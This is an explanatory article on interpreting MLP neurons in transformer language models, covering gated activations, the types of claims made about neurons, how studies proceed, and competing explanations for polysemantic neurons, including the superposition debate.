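# Explaining MLP neurons in language models: why neurons look mixed, and how much data an explanation needs

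## MLP neurons and the kinds of claim made about them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately through a wide hidden layer. The units of that hidden layer are the neurons. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, have long hoped to explain a model by saying what its neurons do.

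Researchers disagree about how well individual MLP neurons can be explained. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls that an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same essay estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron responses in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, have one main job. Better models and tools may account for much of the gap, but the two figures also measure different things.

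### One token through an MLP block

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every block computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for each token in its vocabulary.

An MLP block first rescales the incoming vector to a standard size, producing $x$. Each neuron has a list of input weights as long as $x$. The block multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one number per neuron. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy case with three entries: the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and the weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) give 0.666. The block then applies a nonlinear function to this number. The simplest is ReLU, which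 keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Under ReLU, this neuron has an activation of 0.666, while another with weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92) has a sum of about −3.02 and therefore an activation of zero.

GPT-2, the model family that OpenAI released in 2019, uses a smoothed version of ReLU called GELU. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the activation of neuron $j$ as

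$$a_j = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $b_j$ is a learned constant and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector $w_{\text{out}}^{j}$, as long as the residual stream. The block multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results:

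$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_{\text{out}}^{j} + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Only the number $a_j$ changes from one token to the next, so the neuron always pushes the residual stream in the same direction, apart from the sign.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most newer models use a gated design called SwiGLU; *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among them. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, a gate and a linear input. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation, leaving out constants, as

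$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}^{j}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

For large positive $g$, SiLU (also called Swish) is almost equal to $g$. For large negative $g$ it is almost zero, and in between it dips to about −0.28. The gate therefore determines whether the neuron is on, and the linear input determines the sign of its activation.

Suppose the gate value is 4. A linear input of 2 then gives an activation of about 7.9, and a linear input of −2 gives about −7.9. Both are strong activations, but the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second, and the texts that produce the two cases may have little in common. Researchers therefore treat each sign, or pole, as a separate response that needs its own explanation. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B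 that promotes "when" at its negative pole and suppresses it at its positive pole. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17, so normally only their positive pole matters.

Whether a pole is positive or negative is an accident of training, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses the neuron's activations without changing its effect on the model. A study that looks only at the largest positive activations of a gated model can therefore miss a neuron's main function. For many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, one pole reached much larger magnitudes than the other and was often also easier to interpret.

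The sign gives incomplete information, however. With a gate value of −1 and a linear input of −2, the activation is about +0.5, so the neuron fires weakly and positively even though the gate is nearly closed. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron for which such cases matter. It normally removes the prediction "again" from the residual stream, but when "again" is already weakly present, the slightly negative gate value makes the neuron reinforce it.

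Even small models have many neurons. The GPT-2 figures below come from Gurnee and colleagues, the Llama figures from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the Qwen figures from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The totals are calculated by multiplying these figures.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in the residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
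|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 442,368 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 98,304 | 4,718,592 |

The last model in the table is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 128 small MLP blocks of 768 neurons, and a router sends each token to eight of these blocks, so 6,144 neurons per layer process each token. A gated model has twice as many responses to explain as it has neurons.

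### Why neurons and not arbitrary directions

A researcher could look for meaning along any direction in a model's vectors. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special status, because every block takes its input from the stream through one weight matrix and adds its output through another. If one rotated the whole space and the matrices to match, with a small adjustment for the rescaling step, the model's outputs would be identical but every coordinate would stand for something else.

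MLP neurons are real parts of the mechanism in a way that residual stream coordinates are not. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden layer generally changes the computation. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive 1 and −1, their activations are 1 and 0. If the pair is rotated counterclockwise by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotated back afterwards, the result is 1 and −1.

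Whether MLP neurons match concepts that people would recognize is an empirical question. Gurnee and colleagues tested a related one, whether similar neurons appear in separately trained models. They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point and recorded activations over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the most similar neuron in the others, then repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons. If individual neurons were nothing special, the mixtures would have matched just as well. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) beat the mixtures by more than 0.5 in correlation; in GPT-2 small, 4.16 percent did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and a neuron can be meaningful without having a close match in another model. The result therefore shows that some neurons are privileged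 units but leaves the status of the rest open.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also accept that concepts need not line up with single neurons. But they found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a long learned list.

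### Four kinds of claim

"This is a neuron for years" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A claim about an MLP neuron may be an input claim, which describes what makes the neuron fire. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines this type of explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the neuron's activation. A good explanation picks out the inputs with high activations and excludes those with low ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues report a neuron that fires approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma. The "only if" part is harder to establish because it covers every case where the previous token has no comma.

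An output claim describes what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Part of this can be found without running the model on any text, since multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding shows which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. One GPT-2 neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

A neuron's output can look unrelated to its input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that, at its negative pole, adds "John" to the prediction for two prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Such mismatches are not unusual. Gerstner and Schütze compared weights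 across all neurons of Llama-3.2-3B and found that only about 25 percent have an output vector close to a direction that the neuron detects. They point out that two vectors at right angles can still represent much the same concept, so the share of neurons with related input and output is probably higher.

One can also test a neuron's output vector by adding a large multiple of it to the residual stream, or subtracting one, and seeing how the output changes. The website *Neuron Persona Library* presents results from doing this for each neuron in Qwen3-8B and asking the model "Who are you?" When the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 was added, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." The added or subtracted vectors were between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. These tests show what a direction can do to the output, which may be very different from what the neuron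 does at the activations it reaches in ordinary text.

A use claim is about what the model uses a neuron's firing for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separates information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. Huang and colleagues propose testing the "years" neuron by giving the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replacing the neuron's activation with the value it takes on a different year. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, its answer should change accordingly. They also audited 300 of the best-scoring descriptions from the 2023 OpenAI project, which had used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. The descriptions were mediocre as input claims. The neurons fired in 64 percent of the cases where the descriptions predicted firing, and the descriptions predicted 50 percent of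 the actual firings. The audit found no support for the descriptions as use claims, because there was no evidence that the neurons carried the named concepts into the model's answers.

Knowing a neuron's output vector is also not enough to tell how the model uses the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose output vectors point at almost no token in the vocabulary. When such a neuron fires, it makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final rescaling step shrinks everything else in it, and the model's prediction becomes more or less confident. A list of the tokens the neuron promotes would not show this effect.

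Finally, a layer claim is about many neurons together, in one layer or a whole model. Cammarata's 90 percent is such a claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make another in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on every pass, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. A collection of well-explained single neurons can't establish a layer claim, because somebody chose those neurons. Comparisons between models also depend on whether one counts the share of neurons or their number. At the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one does (21.5 against 37.9 percent), but about twenty times as many neurons per token.

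### How a study proceeds

Most studies of neurons go through the same five steps, though the order can vary and some studies skip one.

1. Collect texts. These form the probing dataset, on which the researcher will run the model. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of mixed text, Gerstner and Schütze 20 million tokens for their case studies.
2. Record activations. The quantities are awkward. Gurnee and colleagues reckoned that storing all activations of two models over their dataset would take 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals instead. Another shortcut is to keep only the passages on which each neuron fires most strongly, at the price of losing sight of its weaker firings.
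3. Pick neurons. Gurnee and colleagues examined in detail those that recurred across models. Gerstner and Schütze picked neurons that they expected to be interpretable, and they grant that critics could call this cherry-picking.
4. Describe them. A person, or another language model, looks at the passages and writes a phrase or a sentence that is meant to cover them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before writing.
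5. Test the description. For an input claim this means predicting activations and comparing them with the real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the test texts must not overlap with those behind the description, since a description can otherwise succeed by fitting the quirks of its own examples. A use claim needs an intervention, such as ablation: set the activation to zero or to its average and measure what changes in the output.

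An error at an early step carries through to the end. For example, if the probing dataset contains no chemistry, even a carefully written explanation will omit that a neuron also fires on chemical formulas, and testing the explanation on more texts of the same sort will not reveal the omission.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

At the fourth step, researchers often find that the passages for one neuron do not belong together. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to one. The definition needs the word "seemingly" because, as Tigges and colleagues point out, responses that look unrelated may turn out to share something once the computation behind them is clearer. They also note that the label depends on what one counts as a single concept. The label depends on the kind of claim too. The "John"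 neuron looks polysemantic if one goes by its prompts, which include a hacking tool and a Gospel, but monosemantic if one goes by its output, which is a single name.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature, which would make them polysemantic.

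A neuron can look polysemantic without superposition. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, feature A sets the activations to (1, 1) and feature B sets them to (1, −1). The first neuron responds positively to both features, so it looks polysemantic. However, the two features are at right angles, and a 45-degree rotation separates them perfectly. Now suppose the same two neurons represent three features, 120 degrees apart. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, and a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up −0.5 from each of the others that is present. This is superposition, and the network can tolerate the interference only if the features rarely occur together.

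Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron looks mixed, and superposition is one candidate explanation for it. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes every polysemantic neuron look like proof of superposition. Cammarata calls superposition the leading explanation and accepts that researchers saw neurons that looked mixed, but argues that superposition was not the cause.

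## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers noticed mixed neurons in image models well before they looked for them in language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. A year later, Olah and colleagues showed a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and concluded that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

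At least six things may cause a neuron to respond to unrelated inputs: superposition, accidents of training, features that don't line up with single neurons, words with several senses, the neuron's growth from one job into related ones, and faulty measurement. Several of these may affect the same neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that toy models show superposition is possible, but that nobody has measured how much it or the main alternatives contribute to mixed neurons in a trained model. Anyone who finds a mixed neuron therefore has to look for evidence of each cause.

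### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks whose features they knew in advance. The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

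Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features the researchers chose as important.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on how often the features are present. If they are usually present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rare, it stores all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are.

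Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability $p$ of being present. The network stores the first minus the second, so $h$ is 1, −1 or 0. Applying a ReLU to $h$ recovers the first feature, and applying it to $-h$ recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, because they cancel to 0 and both look absent. The total expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. A network that stores only the first feature and always guesses that the second is absent has an expected squared error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is between 0 and one half. For features present 1 percent of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

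In thousands of dimensions, overlap costs much less. Take two random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Their dot product is a sum of $d$ small products, each with a variance of about $1/d^2$, so the sum has a variance of $1/d$ and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Now suppose that $k$ other features are active at strength 1 while a neuron reads along one feature's direction. Each of them adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with a random sign. The errors partly cancel, so the total grows with $\sqrt{k}$ and not with $k$:

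$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{k/d}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. With $k = 20$ features active at once, the noise is about 0.07, so a present feature gives a reading near 1 and an absent one a reading near 0, give or take 0.07. A neuron with its threshold at 0.5 would fire wrongly only if the error reached seven times its typical size, so errors like this would be very rare even with a million stored features. With 1,000 features active at once, however, the noise is about 0.49, and roughly one absent feature in six would pass the same threshold. The noise grows with the number of features active at once and does not depend on the number stored.

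This calculation assumes random, independent directions, which trained networks may not have. It also does not by itself explain mixed neurons, because a neuron with a suitable threshold can respond to only one feature even when the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions. Neurons become mixed if the hidden layer also represents more features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested this case by putting a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that its units became real neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron carried one feature when features were common and several when they were rare. At intermediate frequencies, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. They acknowledged that this setup is flawed because the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task, so training favors solutions that don't rely on it. In a further experiment, the network needed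 the ReLU to compute absolute values, and it could do so even for features in superposition. They still considered it very unclear which of these findings apply to real networks.

If superposition is the cause, unrelated things that share a neuron should rarely occur together. In the toy models, features that tend to occur together had separate directions where there was room, and features that exclude each other tended to share directions. Other neurons would also have to help tell the responses apart, since one neuron's activation is ambiguous. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites some evidence for this, a 2023 study by Gurnee and others, who found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia family of language models but could recover clean concepts from small combinations of them. Superposition would explain that result, but so would features whose directions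 don't line up with individual neurons.

### Accidents of training

A neuron can also end up with two unrelated features when the layer has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Weights are random before training, so some neuron will happen to respond to dogs slightly more than the others do, and training amplifies that response. If training also favors sparse activations, only that neuron keeps responding to dogs. If the same neuron also happened to start with the strongest response to airplanes, it may end up responding to both.

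An earlier report on the project, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this should happen. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same leading neuron. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about $n^2/2m$. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 50 collisions, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Collisions only become unlikely when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, so preventing them by widening the layer would take close to a million neurons in this example.

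The toy network in the report resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, with an added penalty on the size of activations. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pulls all weights down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature has a single neuron. Two features can collide by ending up on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training drives at least one weight to zero. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates the features and both can stay. About half of the collisions should therefore last, and the number of mixed neurons in the experiments followed the predicted trend.

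These mixed neurons have one feature at each pole, so someone who described each pole separately would find two clean responses and would not see the neuron as mixed.

One reader of the report objected that its training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did the network no harm. If that is the reason neurons were shared, there would be far fewer mixed neurons, perhaps none, when features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice, but that the effect needs measuring. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in real training, though Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds some informal evidence from networks trained on small tasks that have a clean solution with one feature per neuron.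 Even networks wide enough to solve these tasks perfectly tended to end up with mixed neurons.

To recognize an accidental pairing of features, one can retrain the model from different random starting weights. A purely accidental pairing should rarely recur, unlike one that comes from the data. *Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes fixing the neuron by copying it, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes one feature. This would not work well as a test for accidental pairings, because adding a neuron would also relieve superposition.

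### Features at an angle to the neurons

Features can be at right angles to each other and still not line up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of two neurons that both respond to two features. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, explain polysemanticity mainly this way. They mention work by Dreyer and colleagues, who found one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Since many coordinate systems can describe the same vectors, Solinsky and Pakhomov see no reason to expect each coordinate to mean something.

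This reasoning works for the residual stream but is incomplete for MLP neurons. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that nonlinearities encourage features to line up with neurons to some extent, so an explanation is still needed for why some features would not line up.

One reason is that the computation may call for a mixture. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small ReLU network that learns to multiply two numbers. The product can be written as

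$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

and the network can approximate the two squares with neurons that read $x+y$ or $x-y$. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ has an activation of 1 when $x$ is 2 and $y$ is 0, and also when $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 2. A researcher who varied one number at a time would conclude that this neuron detects two unrelated things. But the network has four neurons for two quantities, so it has no need for superposition. One could also say that $x+y$ is the natural feature here and that the researcher started from the wrong ones.

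Another reason is that two properties may occur together in the training data without anyone noticing, so a single neuron for their combination is efficient. According to the essay, neither reason is likely to explain the most blatant cases in language models, where a neuron responds to things that seem unrelated.

One could in principle test for this source by looking for a rotation that separates the features, since no such rotation would exist under superposition. But the test requires a full list of the features, and nobody has one for a language model.

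### Words with several senses

A neuron may fire on "bank" in both an article about loans and a story about a river just because it responds to the word, but it looks polysemantic if one compares meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this confounds the usual statistics. They took 407 English words, each with clearly different senses, from a corpus where people had labeled each word's sense. They compared MLP activations for four kinds of sentence pair: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, two synonyms, and two unrelated words.

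In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word in different senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms, where identical patterns would score 1. The effect weakens in later layers, where the model has had more opportunity to use the context. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a share of the gap between the most similar and least similar kinds of pair, and this share fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2.

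Ait Hou and Hwa then applied a standard polysemanticity score to the same data. Among the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent shared a word form. This figure comes from a dataset of ambiguous words, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary text. When they corrected the score to account for neurons that fire reliably on particular words, 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 were no longer flagged, and 10.4 percent on average across layers. They consider this a conservative lower bound, but about nine in ten flagged neurons still need another explanation after the correction.

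Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the autoencoder features that were active on these words did not distinguish their senses. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a feature that fires on 232 ambiguous words and on 47.5 percent of all inputs, and they conclude that it encodes word form. This example is less convincing, because a feature that fires on almost half of all inputs can't be identifying any particular word.

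This source is relatively easy to test for by replacing the word with a synonym and, separately, using the original word in another sense. If the activation disappears with the synonym but stays with the new sense, the neuron responds to the word form.

### Growth from one job into related ones

Cammarata's essay proposes that most apparent polysemanticity develops when a neuron that detects one pattern extends to related ones during training, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. Cammarata watched neurons do this. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", the two responses would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

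Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and many researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata instead blames faults in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Since the size hadn't changed, a simple shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret.

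Cammarata also trained versions of the classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things together, the smallest versions should have been the most mixed. This is good evidence about that classifier but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more varied material. It also depends on Cammarata's own judgment of what counts as interpretable.

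The main evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In these audits, an estimated 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on the layer, on how weak an activation one includes, and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count together. In the fairly small sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of poles had no arbitrary mixtures among their strong activations. The essay presents its overall claim as a working hypothesis.

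Recursive generalization explains which things end up on the same neuron. It doesn't fully explain why "do it yourself" didn't get its own neuron, and a limited number of neurons could be part of the reason. Cammarata's smaller image models provide some evidence for this, since each of their neurons responded to a wider range of things. Recursive generalization differs from superposition on whether the things one neuron responds to are connected.

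Researchers can use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, to test directly whether a neuron's responses developed from one another. If they did, they should appear one after the other, each new response close to an earlier one. Without checkpoints, researchers can search the finished neuron's activations for intermediate cases, such as "diy" in this example.

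### Artifacts of measurement

Some neurons look mixed only because of how researchers recorded or sorted their activations. In a gated model, ranking passages by absolute activation puts strong positive and strong negative activations on one list, so a neuron can look polysemantic even if each sign corresponds to one clear kind of passage.

Treating weak activations like strong ones has a similar effect. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic that activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. If one samples passages from the whole activation range and weights them equally, these neurons seem to have several functions.

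A loose threshold can make many neurons look mixed. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a GPT-2 neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most active neurons for more than one class of text. In IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, the most active sets for the two classes overlapped by more than 60 percent. But two sets of that size chosen at random would share about 30 percent of their neurons, and any neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both. The result is weak evidence that the neurons combine unrelated concepts.

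A neuron can also look mixed because a tool examines the wrong part of the text. In many of the passages where the Titanic neuron seemed to respond to something unrelated, the next word was "boat". Cammarata's tool missed this because it judged each passage only by the text before the activation. The neuron's function may be to help predict that next word, which isn't in the model's input either.

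Some of these errors make neurons look less mixed than they are. For example, a study that records only a neuron's strongest activations will miss a second kind of input that activates it only moderately.

### What makes neurons specialize

If mixed neurons have a cause in the architecture, one might be able to design them away. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2022. They replaced the activation function in the MLP blocks with one called SoLU:

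$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

The softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values. A layer with the values (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps about 3.8 of its total of 4, while one with the values (1, 1, 1, 1) keeps only 1 of the same total. The function shrinks features that are spread over several neurons more than features concentrated in one.

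The researchers compared ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, the largest with 50 billion parameters, and drew 60 neurons from each model. Raters looked at passages on which each neuron fired heavily, without knowing which model it came from. They quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35 percent of the neurons from ordinary models and 60 percent of those from SoLU models.

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models that were 30 to 50 percent smaller, as one would expect if superposition had been helping the models. Adding a normalization step after SoLU restored the performance, but the researchers suspected that it did so by letting models store features in superposition again, using small activations that the step scales up. Their raters saw only passages where neurons fired strongly, so they would have missed such features. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier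 to read while hiding others.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied when neurons specialize without any such pressure. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters. A different input coordinate determined the right answer in each cluster, and the networks received no cluster labels. They called a neuron specialized if its input weights lined up closely with the directions that matter for one cluster, and monosemantic if it also activated mainly on that cluster. In the table below, "mainly" means that the cluster accounted for more than half of the neuron's total squared activation. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

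| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialized (% of active) | Monosemantic (% of specialized) | Both (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 66 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 46 | 36 |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44 | 96 | 42 |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 58 | 72 | 41 |

If the weight directions were random, practically no neurons would count as specialized, so training produced this structure. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that as the number of clusters grows, a network with this structure can succeed with far fewer examples than methods that look for one set of important directions for all the data.

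However, a neuron whose weights specialize in one cluster can still respond to others. With GELU, more than half of the specialized neurons got most of their activation from other clusters, probably because the coordinate that matters in one cluster also varies in the other 24. A neuron that reads that coordinate will fire in those clusters too unless something turns it off. A gate can do that, which would explain why the gated networks did better. Most current language models are gated, unlike GPT-2, so some of the difference between older and newer neuron studies may come from the models studied. These results may not carry over to language models, though, because the data here had well-separated clusters, unlike text.

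### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition but now rejects it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

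Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This is because the residual stream has much more need for compression, and superposition in both places would create too much interference, which the model would probably lack the resources to correct. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons. That would be surprising if the layer computed more features than it has neurons, provided the method finds all the components. Shone and Dunlap add evidence from neurons' outputs, where a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

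There are still good reasons to take superposition seriously. Elhage and colleagues showed that it arises in ordinary training when features are rare, as many properties of text are. SoLU models also lost performance, which is hard to explain if neurons had no extra features to represent. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into more neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where neurons had been representing the most features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider the side effects of superposition a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining a whole model.

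Part of the disagreement is about what superposition predicts. Cammarata describes it as packing concepts together arbitrarily, so a neuron that responds to related concepts counts against it. But in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the arrangement of features depended on which features occur together. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that polysemantic structure carries over between language models with different architectures and training, and they still call it superposition. A recurring or meaningful pairing is therefore evidence that the pairing is not an accident of training, but it does not rule out superposition.

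The disagreement also depends on weak activations. Cammarata's figures mostly cover strong activations, where neurons look clean. The SoLU researchers suspected that superposition survives in small activations, which an audit like Cammarata's would mostly miss, so both could be right about the same model. The technical companion to Cammarata's essay, by Tigges and colleagues, addresses how much weak activations matter to a model's output, which is a question about whole layers.

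Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because they run only some of their neurons on each token and so can have more of them. Testing this could help show whether superposition is the main cause of mixed neurons, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test. Cammarata's impression is that ordinary and mixture-of-experts models are about equally clean, which fits poorly with superposition as the main cause. However, an audit that already finds 90 percent of poles clean leaves little room for a difference.

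A neuron can be mixed for more than one reason, so it makes sense to start with the easiest checks, which are for measurement artifacts and word senses. Tests that need retraining are impractical for most large models, though developers of some open models publish checkpoints.

| Source | Telltale sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | The things that share the neuron rarely occur together, and other neurons tell them apart | Find small groups of neurons that separate the responses; train wider versions and see whether the neuron splits |
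| Accident of training | The pairing has no connection in meaning or in the data, and the layer has neurons to spare | Retrain from other random starting weights and see whether the pairing recurs |
| Features at an angle to the neurons | Several neurons respond to the same few things in different proportions | Look for a rotation that gives each feature its own axis |
| Words with several senses | The passages share a spelling but not a meaning | Swap in a synonym, then use the same word in another sense |
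| Growth into related jobs | Intermediate cases connect the responses | Follow the neuron through training checkpoints |
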